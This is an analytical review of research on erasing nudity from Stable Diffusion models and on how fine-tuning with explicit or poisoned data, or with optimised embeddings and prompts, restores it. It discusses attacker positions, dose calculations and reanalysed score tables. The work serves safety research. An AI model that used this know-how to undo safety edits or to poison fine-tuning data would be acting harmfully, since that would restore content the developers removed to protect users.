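# Restoring erased nudity and violence in image generators through poisoned fine-tuning data

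## Concept erasure, fine-tuning and the threat of poisoned data

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description. Experiments on making such programs safe mostly use Stable Diffusion, a family of generators from Stability AI. Its weights (the model's parameters) are open, so anyone can download them, run the model and train it further. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of web images, some of which showed naked people or violence, and the finished model could draw both. One remedy is concept erasure, in which a developer changes the weights of the finished generator (the base model) so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content. The result is called an erased model.

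After release, people fine-tune erased models on their own pictures or on pictures collected from others, and some of that data may come from someone who wants to restore the erased content. How far a developer can trust a released model depends on how much of this poisoned data it takes to undo the erasure, and on whether the erasure removed the knowledge from the weights in the first place.

Developers had tried other remedies before erasure. The first public Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored unsafe images, but because the code was also public, users could switch the filter off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 test prompts. A nudity detector found exposed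 body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of about half.

Their own method needed only the name of the unwanted concept and a short training run. They concluded that because the edit is in the weights, a user who has the weights cannot get around it, and the developer can distribute the weights safely. Much of the later research in effect tests that claim.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

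Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, and it learns by predicting noise. The training program takes an image $x$ (in practice a compressed version of it, called a latent) and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$. The amount depends on a time step $t$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

At small $t$ the picture is nearly clean, and at the largest $t$ almost nothing of it remains. The network, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy picture, the time step and the caption $c$, and has to work out what noise went in. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, write the training loss as

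$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

which is the average squared gap between the true noise and the predicted noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts predicted noise step by step until an image is left.

During training, the program sometimes replaces the caption with an empty string, written $\emptyset$. The same network can therefore give two predictions for any noisy picture, one with the prompt and one without. The difference between them, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\emptyset,t)$, is the effect of the prompt. When generating an image, the program multiplies this difference by a facter greater than one so that the image follows the prompt more closely, a technique called classifier-free guidance. Several erasure methods work by altering this difference.

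The words of a prompt enter the network through cross-attention layers. A separate text encoder first turns each piece of the prompt into a vector, its embedding $c_i$. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) explains that two matrices then turn the embedding into a key, $k_i=W_kc_i$, and a value, $v_i=W_vc_i$. Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query $q$. The layer compares each query with the keys, converts the matches into weights through a softmax, and uses those weights to sum the values. Roughly, a word's key determines where in the picture it acts, and its value determines what it contributes there.

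Layers outside cross-attention do not receive the text directly. The 2023 erasure paper illustrates this with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers added car features only when the word was present, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, added them both times. Other layers therefore also hold knowledge of how a thing looks, and an edit to the cross-attention layers leaves those layers unchanged.

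### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually with the same loss as before. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the existing weights and learns a small add-on. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d_{in}$ rows and $d_{out}$ columns, the new matrix is

$$\hat W=W+BD$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $D$ has only $r$ rows, and $r$ is far smaller than either side of $W$. Take a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and set $r$ to 8. Full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers and LoRA adjusts 16,000.

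Neither variant's loss includes a term for keeping an erased concept out. The loss rewards accurate noise prediction on the pictures and captions in the new dataset. If those pictures show naked bodies, weights that draw naked bodies have a lower loss, so training moves the model towards those weights.

### What erasure methods change

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of the 2023 paper on erasing concepts, came first. Gandikota and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the base model, with weights $\theta^*$, and train a second copy to match an altered target whenever it receives the unwanted concept $c$:

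$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\emptyset,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\emptyset,t)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the concept's effect on the prediction. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this term to the unconditional prediction, whereas ESD subtracts a multiple of it, so after training the word "nudity" steers the image away from nudity. ESD needs no image dataset, because the copy being trained generates partly denoised images from the concept's name and the frozen copy supplies the target for each.

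Increasing the strength $\eta$ removes more nudity but lowers accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects. At $\eta=1$ the method removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered accuracy by 7%. At $\eta=10$ it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, which suits a concept tied to a word, such as an artist's name. ESD-u trains all the other layers, and its inventors chose it for nudity because a model may draw nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the 4,703 test prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

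*Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) found that ESD-x removed nudity better than ESD-u. With both variants run at a higher strength, nudity appeared in 14% of ESD-x's images and 43% of ESD-u's, against 74% for the base model. The test prompts all mentioned the body explicitly, while many of those in the original test do not. This probably explains much of the disagreement, since ESD-x edits the cross-attention layers and so acts through the words of the prompt.

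Kim and colleagues proposed a gentler target, which they named safe self-distillation diffusion (SDD):

$$\mathcal{L}_{SDD}=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\mathrm{sg}\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\emptyset,t)\right)\rVert_2^2$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training changes only the first prediction, moving it towards the second. The model learns to respond to the concept's name as it would to a blank prompt. ESD with $\eta=0$ has nearly the same target, but takes it from the frozen base model, while SDD takes it from the model in training. To limit damage to other abilities, SDD also keeps a slowly moving average of the weights, which generates the noisy pictures and is used as the final model. Nudity fell to 1.7% of images when the researchers erased nudity alone and to 12.6% when they erased twenty harmful concepts together.

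Unified concept editing (UCE) does away with training. It treats the key and value matrices as a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which takes less than a minute to compute. Let $E$ be the embeddings to erase, each with a harmless replacement $c_i^*$, and $P$ the embeddings to preserve. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the problem as

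$$\min_W\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{old}c_i^*\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{old}c_j\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W^{old}\rVert_F^2$$

The first sum sends each erased word to the output of its replacement. For nudity the replacement is the empty prompt. The second sum holds the preserved words in place, and the last term discourages large changes overall. The solution is

$$W=W^{old}\Big(\sum_E c_i^*c_i^T+\lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2I\Big)\Big(\sum_E c_ic_i^T+\lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2I\Big)^{-1}$$

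A small case makes the effect easier to see. With a single erased embedding $c$ and no preserved ones, the formula reduces to

$$W=W^{old}+\frac{W^{old}(c^*-c)\,c^T}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda_2}$$

The edit acts along only one direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so it affects any other embedding $e$ only in proportion to its overlap with $c$. If $e$ is orthogonal to $c$, it passes through unchanged.

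Gong and colleagues exploited that gap and then tried to close it. They computed an embedding whose keys and values in the edited model were as close as possible to those of "nudity" in the base model. The UCE model, which drew landscapes and other unrelated scenes when prompted with the word "nudity", drew nudes again when given this embedding. Their method, RECE, uses the UCE formula to erase the embedding too, then derives another and repeats. It runs three rounds for nudity, and the whole process takes about three seconds. Erasing unconstrained embeddings damaged pictures of unrelated things, so RECE adds a penalty that keeps each one small.

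*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), short for mass concept erasure, combines closed-form edits with training. Text encoders spread the meaning of a word over its neighbours. When the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the marker that ends the text, the base model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore begins with a closed-form edit that makes the neighbouring words' keys and values match those they would have beside a harmless term. It then trains a separate LoRA for each concept. The base model draws eight images of the concept, a segmentation program marks where the concept appears, and training reduces the attention from those regions to the concept's name. A final closed-form step merges all the LoRAs into one set of weights. Lu and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts this way.

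All of these procedures alter what the network does when it receives a concept's name or an embedding close to it. None of them removes the offending images from the training data and retrains the model from scratch. Gandikota and colleagues noted that research on machine unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain training items. They did not attempt this, because nobody can list every picture from which a model learned what nudity looks like. The erased model starts from the base model's weights, and most of them change little. UCE and RECE change only the key and value matrices. Researchers disagree about whether the knowledge is gone or has only lost its usual trigger.

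The methods date from 2023 and 2024 but are still in use. In October, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still used ESD, UCE and RECE as baselines. They fit newer generators less well. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD in its original form does not work with Stable Diffusion 3, which belongs to a newer class called flow-matching models. These models predict a velocity from noise towards image rather than the noise itself, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) had to rewrite the ESD loss for them. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE carries over to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, while MACE cannot handle autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece. Most of what is known about undoing erasure comes from the older models.

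### Who supplies the poison

A poisoned sample is an image and caption that someone places in a training set to change what the trained model does. Here the aim is relearning, which is the return of erased content after a weight update. People in different positions might want this, and they face different obstacles.

One attacker is a contributor to someone else's dataset. Suppose a studio collects pictures from the public to teach an erased model a new drawing style. The contributor can add a few poisoned images but can't control the rest of the data or how the studio trains the model, and can't edit the weights directly. The studio wants a safe model and would delete the images if it noticed them.

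A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has more control. The customer uploads the whole dataset, and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights on its own machines. The obstacle is the provider's screening. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, encountered screening when they asked a proprietary image service to replace the face in a photograph of a celebrity. The service blocked the first request after generating the picture and blocked a reworded one before generating anything. That service makes and edits images, and a fine-tuning service may well check its uploads more loosely or more strictly.

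The last kind of attacker has downloaded the model's weights. Nobody inspects this person's data, so they have no reason to disguise it or use it sparingly. The contributor and the customer must hide their samples, so the number needed matters a great deal to them, because ten or so images among thousands may escape notice where five hundred would not. For someone who holds open weights, that number is only a measure of effort. Gao and colleagues are concerned with this last attacker, who maliciously fine-tunes a model that its developer has already released.

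Fine-tuning datasets also differ in how much harmful data they contain, regardless of the attacker's position. In malicious fine-tuning, all the data is harmful. In benign fine-tuning, all of it is harmless and nobody is trying to restore erased concepts, but *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) found that even harmless data can undo erasure. Poisoning in the proper sense involves a mixed dataset, mostly harmless with some poisoned samples. An attacker who contributes data to someone else's dataset creates this mixture, and a careful attacker who is the customer would upload one.

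Mixed data is also the hardest condition to interpret. If a model relearns nudity after training on 950 harmless pictures and 50 poisoned ones, the harmless pictures may have caused some of the relearning. Separating the two effects requires a second run of the same length, with harmless pictures replacing the 50 poisoned ones. Nor can an experiment with wholly harmful data show how a model would respond to a small amount of it. The result is closer to an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve with the same amount of training.

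An older literature also uses the terms "poisoning" and "unlearning" together, but for a different danger. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite attacks that exploit the deletion procedure itself and succeed even when the deletion is perfect. Relearning, by contrast, depends on training after the erasure.

### Measuring what comes back

To test an erased model, researchers generate images from a set of prompts and use a classifier to count the unsafe ones. They usually use the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a public set of 4,703 prompts that Patrick Schramowski and colleagues gathered from real users' inputs to Stable Diffusion. The prompts cover sexual content, violence, self-harm, hate and other categories. Many contain no explicit words, so I2P is a fair test of whether a model produces unsafe images without being explicitly asked for them.

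The choice of prompts can affect scores more than anything else. The 796 flagged images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 amount to 17% of the full set. Gao and colleagues used only I2P's nudity subset, on which the same model had a nudity score (the percentage of generated images in which a detector finds nudity) of 97%. Differences between scores from different papers may therefore reflect the prompts rather than the models.

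The detector is usually NudeNet, a free program that marks body parts in an image and attaches a confidence to each. What counts as nudity then depends on which parts a researcher includes and how much confidence they require. Gong and colleagues counted every detection above a confidence of 0.6 on the full I2P set, including feet, bellies and armpits. Their totals look rather different once those are taken apart (the split is simple addition from their published counts):

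| Model | All detections | Feet, belly, armpits | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 342 | 304 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 485 | 294 | 191 |
| UCE | 186 | 111 | 75 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 88 | 33 |
| RECE | 66 | 48 | 18 |

The order of the models stays the same, but body parts that a beach photograph would show make up more than half of the base model's "nudity" and nearly three quarters of RECE's.

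NudeNet also flags nudity that is not there. Gandikota and colleagues noted in 2023 that it reports male genitalia too often, and they found none when they checked ESD's images by hand. In the VisualErase paper of October 2026, Xiang and colleagues attacked their own erased model with optimised prompts. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, but by their stricter test none of the 118 contained recognisable explicit anatomy. The false alarms they print include blurred patches that resemble censorship, bare male torsos, fully covered people, suits of armour and puppets.

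The replacement rule combines NudeNet's confidence with the output of LlavaGuard, a model that assesses image safety. On ordinary prompts for nudity, the base model's nudity rate was 94% when measured by NudeNet at a confidence threshold of 0.45, but 36% under the new rule. The rate dropped from 21% to 2.5% for ESD and from 25% to zero for UCE.

The new rule also calls for caution. Xiang and colleagues designed it, and it favours their own method, which often blurs bodies it does not clothe, because the rule counts blur as success. They also set its thresholds to avoid false alarms, accepting that it would miss some real cases. On 83 images with known labels, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed explicit anatomy. The true figure for most erased models probably lies between the two columns. Still, NudeNet's false alarms are serious enough that a low but non-zero score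 is hard to interpret without looking at the pictures.

Violence has no counterpart to NudeNet, so for violence, hate and self-harm researchers use Q16, which classifies whether an image as a whole is inappropriate. Kim and colleagues used it on I2P, and it classified 24% of the base model's images as inappropriate. Because that category covers everything from blood to obscene gestures, the score cannot show which concept came back. For their test of unsafe content, Suriyakumar and colleagues picked I2P prompts with at least a 70% probability of producing an image Q16 would classify as inappropriate, then used Q16 to classify the new images. Any systematic errors in Q16 would therefore affect both the choice of prompts and the results.

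These faults distort any single score more than they distort a comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning, using the same prompts and detector. They can still distort the comparison, because fine-tuning on pictures of people may lead a model to draw more people, and NudeNet sometimes flags people who are fully dressed.

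## Six erased models fine-tuned on explicit images

Gao and colleagues made this kind of before-and-after comparison in their paper on meta-unlearning, first posted in October 2024. They were trying to build erased models that resist relearning, so they also fine-tuned six ordinary erased models on explicit images for comparison.

All six models began as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers used versions of ESD for three. ESD-u-1 and ESD-u-3 change the layers outside cross-attention, at erasure strengths of 1 and 3, and ESD-f-3 changes all layers at strength 3. They used SDD, UCE and RECE for the other three.

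### The training pictures and the test

The researchers fine-tuned each model on three sets of computer-generated images, one set at a time. The one-prompt set came from a single prompt for a naked woman, and the several-prompt set came from five differently worded prompts for the same thing. The clean set came from five prompts for dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees.

The two explicit sets contain nothing harmless, so this is malicious fine-tuning, and mixed datasets need experiments of their own.

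Gao and colleagues list the prompts behind each set but not the number of pictures. Each training step adjusts the weights using a small batch of pictures, so over 300 steps a model would train on each picture in a set of ten many times, but might train on some pictures in a very large set only once. The experiment therefore shows how much training it takes to undo an erasure, but not how many different pictures are needed.

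The researchers tested the models on I2P's nudity prompts before fine-tuning and after 50, 100, 200 and 300 steps. They almost certainly used 142 prompts, because every nudity score they published for the base model and the ordinary erased models matches, to two decimal places, a whole number of images out of 142. The base model's 97.18%, for example, is 138 images. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) used 142 nudity prompts from I2P, and Gao and colleagues cite that paper for their nudity detector. With 142 prompts, one image changes the score by 0.70 percentage points.

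### How far the scores rose

These are the nudity scores, in per cent, for the six erased models:

| Erased model | Before fine-tuning | Several prompts, 100 steps | Several prompts, 300 steps | One prompt, 300 steps | Clean, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.34 | 21.83 | 34.51 | 53.52 | 14.79 |
| ESD-u-3 | 3.52 | 38.73 | 33.80 | 35.92 | 6.34 |
| ESD-f-3 | 6.34 | 56.34 | 55.63 | 59.86 | 14.79 |
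| SDD | 1.41 | 57.04 | 54.23 | 53.52 | 18.31 |
| UCE | 16.90 | 44.37 | 36.62 | 57.75 | 26.76 |
| RECE | 4.93 | 19.72 | 22.54 | 22.54 | 7.75 |

Fine-tuning on explicit images quickly restored nudity in all six models. After 50 steps on the several-prompt set, every score had more than doubled. SDD had the lowest score before fine-tuning, but its score then rose the most steeply. The detector found nudity in 2 of its 142 images before fine-tuning, 47 after 50 steps and 81 after 100. A developer who chose the method with the lowest score at release would therefore have chosen one that 100 steps of fine-tuning could largely undo.

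Erasure that did more damage to general picture quality did not last longer. Gao and colleagues measured quality before fine-tuning with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are closer. ESD-u-3, ESD-f-3 and SDD had lost the most quality, with FIDs between 20.5 and 21.4, compared with 16.71 for the base model. Yet ESD-f-3 and SDD had the highest nudity scores after 100 fine-tuning steps on either explicit set.

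RECE's rate rose least, to 22.54% on both explicit sets. Its FID of 17.47 was close to the base model's, so poor image quality does not explain its resistance. RECE is UCE with extra rounds of erasure, and after 300 steps on the one-prompt set it produced 32 nude images, compared with 82 for UCE. The extra rounds may leave fine-tuning more to undo, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

RECE's low score after fine-tuning doesn't mean the model can no longer draw nudity. When the researchers attacked the same kind of model with optimised prompts and no fine-tuning, they succeeded in 64.79% of cases, nearly three times its score after 300 steps on explicit pictures.

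The paper's explanation for relearning is that an erased model still has harmless knowledge related to the erased concept, such as what skin looks like, and that fine-tuning can build on it. This is plausible for the explicit sets but fits the clean set less well, since pictures of desks and trees are unlikely to teach a model to use its knowledge of skin in a new way.

Gao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model. Versions erased with ESD-u-1 and UCE drew harmful images again after 100 steps of fine-tuning on the several-prompt set. Versions from which ESD-u-1 had erased a cartoon character or a painter's style drew it again after 100 steps on pictures of it. For SDXL, they show example pictures but give no scores, and they did not test violence in either generator. A separate group, Li, Gu and colleagues, reported in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven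 Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025) that state-of-the-art erasure methods largely lose their effect when someone fine-tunes the model afterwards.

### Subtracting the clean run

The other columns of the table should be read in light of the last one. On the several-prompt set, fine-tuning on explicit pictures raised ESD-u-1's score by 28.17 points, from 6.34 to 34.51. Training the same model for the same number of steps on dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees raised it by 8.45 points, from 6.34 to 14.79. Subtracting that rise leaves 19.72 points for the explicit pictures.

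In general, let $S_0$ be the score before fine-tuning, $H_t$ the score after $t$ steps on harmful pictures and $C_t$ the score after $t$ steps on clean ones. Then

$$(H_t-S_0)-(C_t-S_0)=H_t-C_t$$

The starting score cancels, so the effect of the harmful pictures is the difference between the scores of two fine-tuned models. If a paper reports only $S_0$ and $H_t$, it omits the other fine-tuned model's score, so readers can't calculate this effect.

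The next table applies the subtraction to all six models after 300 steps. It counts images out of 142, calculated from the published percentages.

| Erased model | Rise on several prompts | Rise on clean pictures | Several prompts minus clean | One prompt minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 40 | 12 | 28 | 55 |
| ESD-u-3 | 43 | 4 | 39 | 42 |
| ESD-f-3 | 70 | 12 | 58 | 64 |
| SDD | 75 | 24 | 51 | 50 |
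| UCE | 28 | 14 | 14 | 44 |
| RECE | 25 | 4 | 21 | 21 |

On the several-prompt set, the clean rise accounts for between a tenth (ESD-u-3) and half (UCE) of the total. No single correction would work for every method, so each erased model needs its own clean run.

The control matters even more for a poisoning claim than for this experiment. In malicious fine-tuning, the harmful effect is large and remains in every row after the control is subtracted. A contributor who slips a few explicit pictures into a large dataset would presumably have a much smaller effect. If someone did this to ESD-u-1 and reported a rise from 6% to 15% after 300 steps, the poison might have done nothing, even though the score more than doubled, because clean pictures alone took the model to 14.79%.

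The same problem affects defences that screen the data. Even if a filter removed every explicit picture, the studio's model would still be at 14.79%, and anyone comparing that with the 6.34% at release might conclude that the filter had failed.

The subtraction is a sound way to compare the two training sets, but it does not prove that fine-tuning in general caused 8.45 of the 28.17 points in the harmful run, because its effect may overlap with that of the explicit pictures. Clean training and explicit pictures may each be enough to restore nudity for the same test prompt, and the detector counts that image only once.

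The clean set is also an imperfect match because it contains no people. ESD-u-1's 19.72-point difference comes from training on naked women instead of animals and objects, so part of it could be due to the presence of women rather than their nudity. Pictures of clothed women would have been a stricter control.

### How much a few images mean

Gao and colleagues report one score for each combination of model, training set and number of steps, without repeat runs or error bars. A rough error bar is still possible. If a model produces nudity with probability $p$ on each of $n$ prompts, chance alone gives its score a standard error of

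$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For ESD-u-1 after 300 steps on several prompts, $p$ is 0.345 and $n$ is 142, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points. The standard error of the gap between this score and the clean one is about 5 points, so the 95% interval for the 19.72-point gap runs from about 10 to 29. The explicit pictures clearly had an effect, but its size is uncertain by a factor of three. This calculation treats the two sets of images as independent and ignores variation between training runs, which may be the larger problem.

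The effect of the clean pictures is harder to establish for individual models. SDD's rise from 2 images to 26 is far too large to be chance, but ESD-u-3 and RECE each gained only four images by the end, which could easily be chance. A general effect is likely because all 24 scores measured after clean training, across the six models, were higher than the same model's starting score.

Results also vary with the seed, a number that determines the random pattern from which each picture starts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports results for a different set of 200 prompts, tested with one seed and then with 20. With one seed, an erasure method called Receler failed on 7 images and ESD on 9. With 20 seeds, the order reversed, and Receler failed on 251 of 4,000 images and ESD on 212. UCE's failure rate was about 17% in both tests. The large gaps between methods remained when the seeds changed,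 but the small ones did not, so small gaps in Gao and colleagues' table are probably unreliable too.

Neither fine-tuning set consistently produced higher scores, so the results don't show that a narrower set of images does more harm. After 300 steps, ESD-u-1 scored 19 points higher with the one-prompt set than with the several-prompt set, but after 100 steps, five of the six models scored higher with the several-prompt set. Even a consistent difference would be hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets, because it could come from either the variety or the number of images.

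Some scores also fell as training continued. On the several-prompt set, UCE dropped from 68 nude images at 200 steps to 52 at 300, and ESD-u-3 declined steadily from 55 at 100 steps to 48 at 300. On the one-prompt set, ESD-f-3 fell from 73 to 57 and then rose to 85. Chance could explain some of these drops, but the random choice of images would not usually produce a jump as large as the one from 57 to 85.

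A falling score does not necessarily mean a safer model, because long training on a narrow set of pictures can damage a generator until it draws fewer recognisable bodies of any kind. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) describes a related problem in erasure itself. It leaves two methods out of its robustness comparison because their models had collapsed, which made their scores under attack very low. Gao and colleagues measured FID only before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuning caused similar damage here.

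The dips hardly matter to someone who holds the weights, because they can save the model at several points during training and keep the version that works best. The highest point on each curve therefore measures the danger better than the last point does. For UCE on the several-prompt set, the highest point is 47.89% and the last is 36.62%.

### Why no score reached 97%

No erased model returned to the base model's score within 300 steps. The highest score was 60.56%, for ESD-f-3 after 200 steps on the several-prompt set, compared with 97.18% for the base model. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that a good part of the erasure survived.

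Other detectors measured a different amount of recovery. In their appendix, Gao and colleagues scored ESD-f-3 with the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion and with a detector from LAION, a group that publishes image datasets. The safety checker flagged 71.13% of the base model's images, 8.45% of the erased model's, and 57.75% of the erased model's after 300 steps of fine-tuning on several prompts. By that measure, the model regained about four fifths of what it had lost, compared with just over half by the nudity score.

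LAION's detector scores each image for explicitness, and the researchers averaged the scores. The base model averaged 42.29 and the erased model 11.30. Fine-tuning on several prompts raised the average to 44.28 after 100 steps and 49.86 after 300, so by this measure the fine-tuned model's images were more explicit than the base model's. On the one-prompt set, the average peaked at 41.14, slightly below the base model. The average score can exceed the base model's while the percentage of images showing nudity stays below it if fewer images show nudity but those that do are more explicit. The two detectors may also use different criteria.

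The same detector can give very different totals. Gong and colleagues report 646 NudeNet detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports 209, using a confidence threshold of 0.75 and counting only six kinds of body part. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) considered the field's usual metrics so unreliable that they assembled a dataset for training better detectors. The 60% is therefore best compared with Gao and colleagues' other nudity scores, which come from the same detector.

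The 97.18% is also unusually hard to match. Zhang and colleagues generated images with the seeds supplied with the prompts, after checking that the base model could produce the unwanted content. If Gao and colleagues kept the same prompts and seeds, they tested combinations that were already known to work on the base model. Fine-tuning changes the image that a given seed produces, so a model that had relearned everything might still fail to produce the content for some of these combinations.

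Gao and colleagues did not report the base model's result after 300 steps on the same explicit pictures, which would have helped show how much the erased models recovered. If this narrow training lowered the base model from 97% to 65%, an erased model at 60% would have recovered almost completely. If the base model stayed at 97%, the erasure would still have a considerable effect.

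## How few poisoned samples suffice

Gao and colleagues used training sets made up entirely of harmful images, so their results don't show how much risk a studio faces from ten explicit pictures among thousands. "Few" may also refer to the number of harmful images, their share of the dataset, the number of training steps, or how often the training program uses each image. A paper can report a very low figure for one of these while the others are large.

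### Four ways to count a dose

Suppose a dataset holds $N$ images, $k$ of them harmful, and the training program draws $D$ images in all, counting repeats. The number of steps is $D$ divided by the batch size. The program draws each image about $D/N$ times, so the number of harmful draws is

$$H=k\,\frac{D}{N}$$

If 10 of the 1,000 images in a dataset are harmful and the program makes 8,000 draws, it draws harmful images about 80 times, or about 8 times each. With four images per batch, this takes 2,000 steps. The other rows of the table show the effect of a larger dataset, more harmful images or longer training.

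| Dataset | Harmful images | Share | Draws in all | Draws per image | Harmful draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 8,000 | 8 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 8,000 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 8,000 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 80,000 | 8 | 80 |

If the studio adds 9,000 more harmless pictures but trains no longer than before, the program uses the attacker's ten images only about eight times in total and may never reach some of them. If the studio also trains ten times longer, the program again uses them about 80 times.

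A contributor chooses only $k$. The studio can change the dose tenfold through ordinary decisions about data and training time, without knowing the data is poisoned. So "ten images were enough" means little without the dataset size and training length.

It isn't obvious whether the number of harmful draws, their share of all draws, or the number of distinct harmful images should matter most. The number of draws may matter because each one moves the weights a little towards the erased content. The share would matter if the harmless draws in between move the weights back. The number of distinct images may matter because a model probably learns less about a concept from 80 draws from the same ten pictures than from one draw each of 80 different pictures.

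### Explicit pictures mixed into harmless sets

Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a poisoning experiment on erased models. They started with two harmless sets of pictures, one of people and artistic styles from DreamBench++ and one of users' Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the pictures with sexually explicit ones, then fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the result, including ResAlign, their own model trained to resist relearning. They tested the models on I2P's 931 prompts for sexual content and used NudeNet to detect nudity. The base model's nudity score on these prompts was 36%.

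Every model's score rose with the share of explicit pictures. Most ordinary erased models came close to the base model's score once at least 20% of the pictures were explicit. ResAlign scored well below them at every share, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that it also relearns when all the data is harmful.

In absolute terms, this is a small amount of poisoned data. The DiffusionDB set had 100 pictures and the program made 200 draws, so at 20% the model trained on 20 explicit pictures about twice each. The paper's description of the DreamBench++ set could mean either 100 or 200 pictures, so that set had 20 or 40 explicit ones. The number of explicit draws was about 40 in both cases.

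As a share, though, 20% is large. A contributor to a studio's set of 1,000 pictures would have to supply 200 explicit ones to match it, and the studio would surely notice. Li and colleagues plot their scores without tabulating them, and 20% is the share they name when describing the curves. It was enough for most of the models, but it isn't a threshold, and smaller shares may have done much of the same damage.

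The harmless pictures also accounted for much of the effect. Li and colleagues report scores for models fine-tuned on the two collections with no explicit pictures. The "room left" columns are the differences between those scores and the base model's 35.98%.

| Erased model | Before fine-tuning | Harmless DreamBench++ | Room left | Harmless DiffusionDB | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.77 | 16.61 | 19.37 | 22.09 | 13.89 |
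| SafeGen | 11.99 | 31.54 | 4.44 | 33.44 | 2.54 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.83 | 10.38 | 25.60 | 29.75 | 6.23 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.88 | 22.38 | 13.60 | 24.74 | 11.24 |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.33 | 24.67 | 11.31 | 28.32 | 7.66 |
| ResAlign | 0.14 | 1.86 | 34.12 | 6.87 | 29.11 |

SafeGen, which trains a model to blur explicit images, was within three points of the base model after fine-tuning on harmless DiffusionDB pictures. If its score was close to the base model's at 20% contamination, the explicit pictures deserve little of the blame. ESD and AdvUnlearn on DreamBench++ are much better tests, because the harmless pictures left 19 and 26 points for the explicit ones to add. (AdvUnlearn erases concepts by training against adversarial prompts. The two LCFDSD models come from an earlier attempt to resist malicious fine-tuning.)

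The base model's score is not a hard ceiling either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on four other harmless sets, and its score stayed between 32% and 36%. They do not report its score after training on the contaminated sets, and explicit pictures might well raise it.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the number of explicit pictures, their share of the set, and the number of times training draws them. Explicit pictures replaced harmless ones in a set of fixed size, and the number of training steps was also fixed, so going from 10% to 20% doubles all three.

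Li and colleagues doubt that any erased model can fully resist harmful data, because an attacker can teach the erased concept as if it were new, and large generators learn new concepts well from a few examples. One of the harmless sets held five photographs of a particular dog, the standard number for teaching a model to draw one animal. If they are right, restoring a concept with few harmful samples is weak evidence that the old knowledge was still in the weights, since a model might learn the concept from scratch almost as quickly.

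### Five images in a model that was never erased

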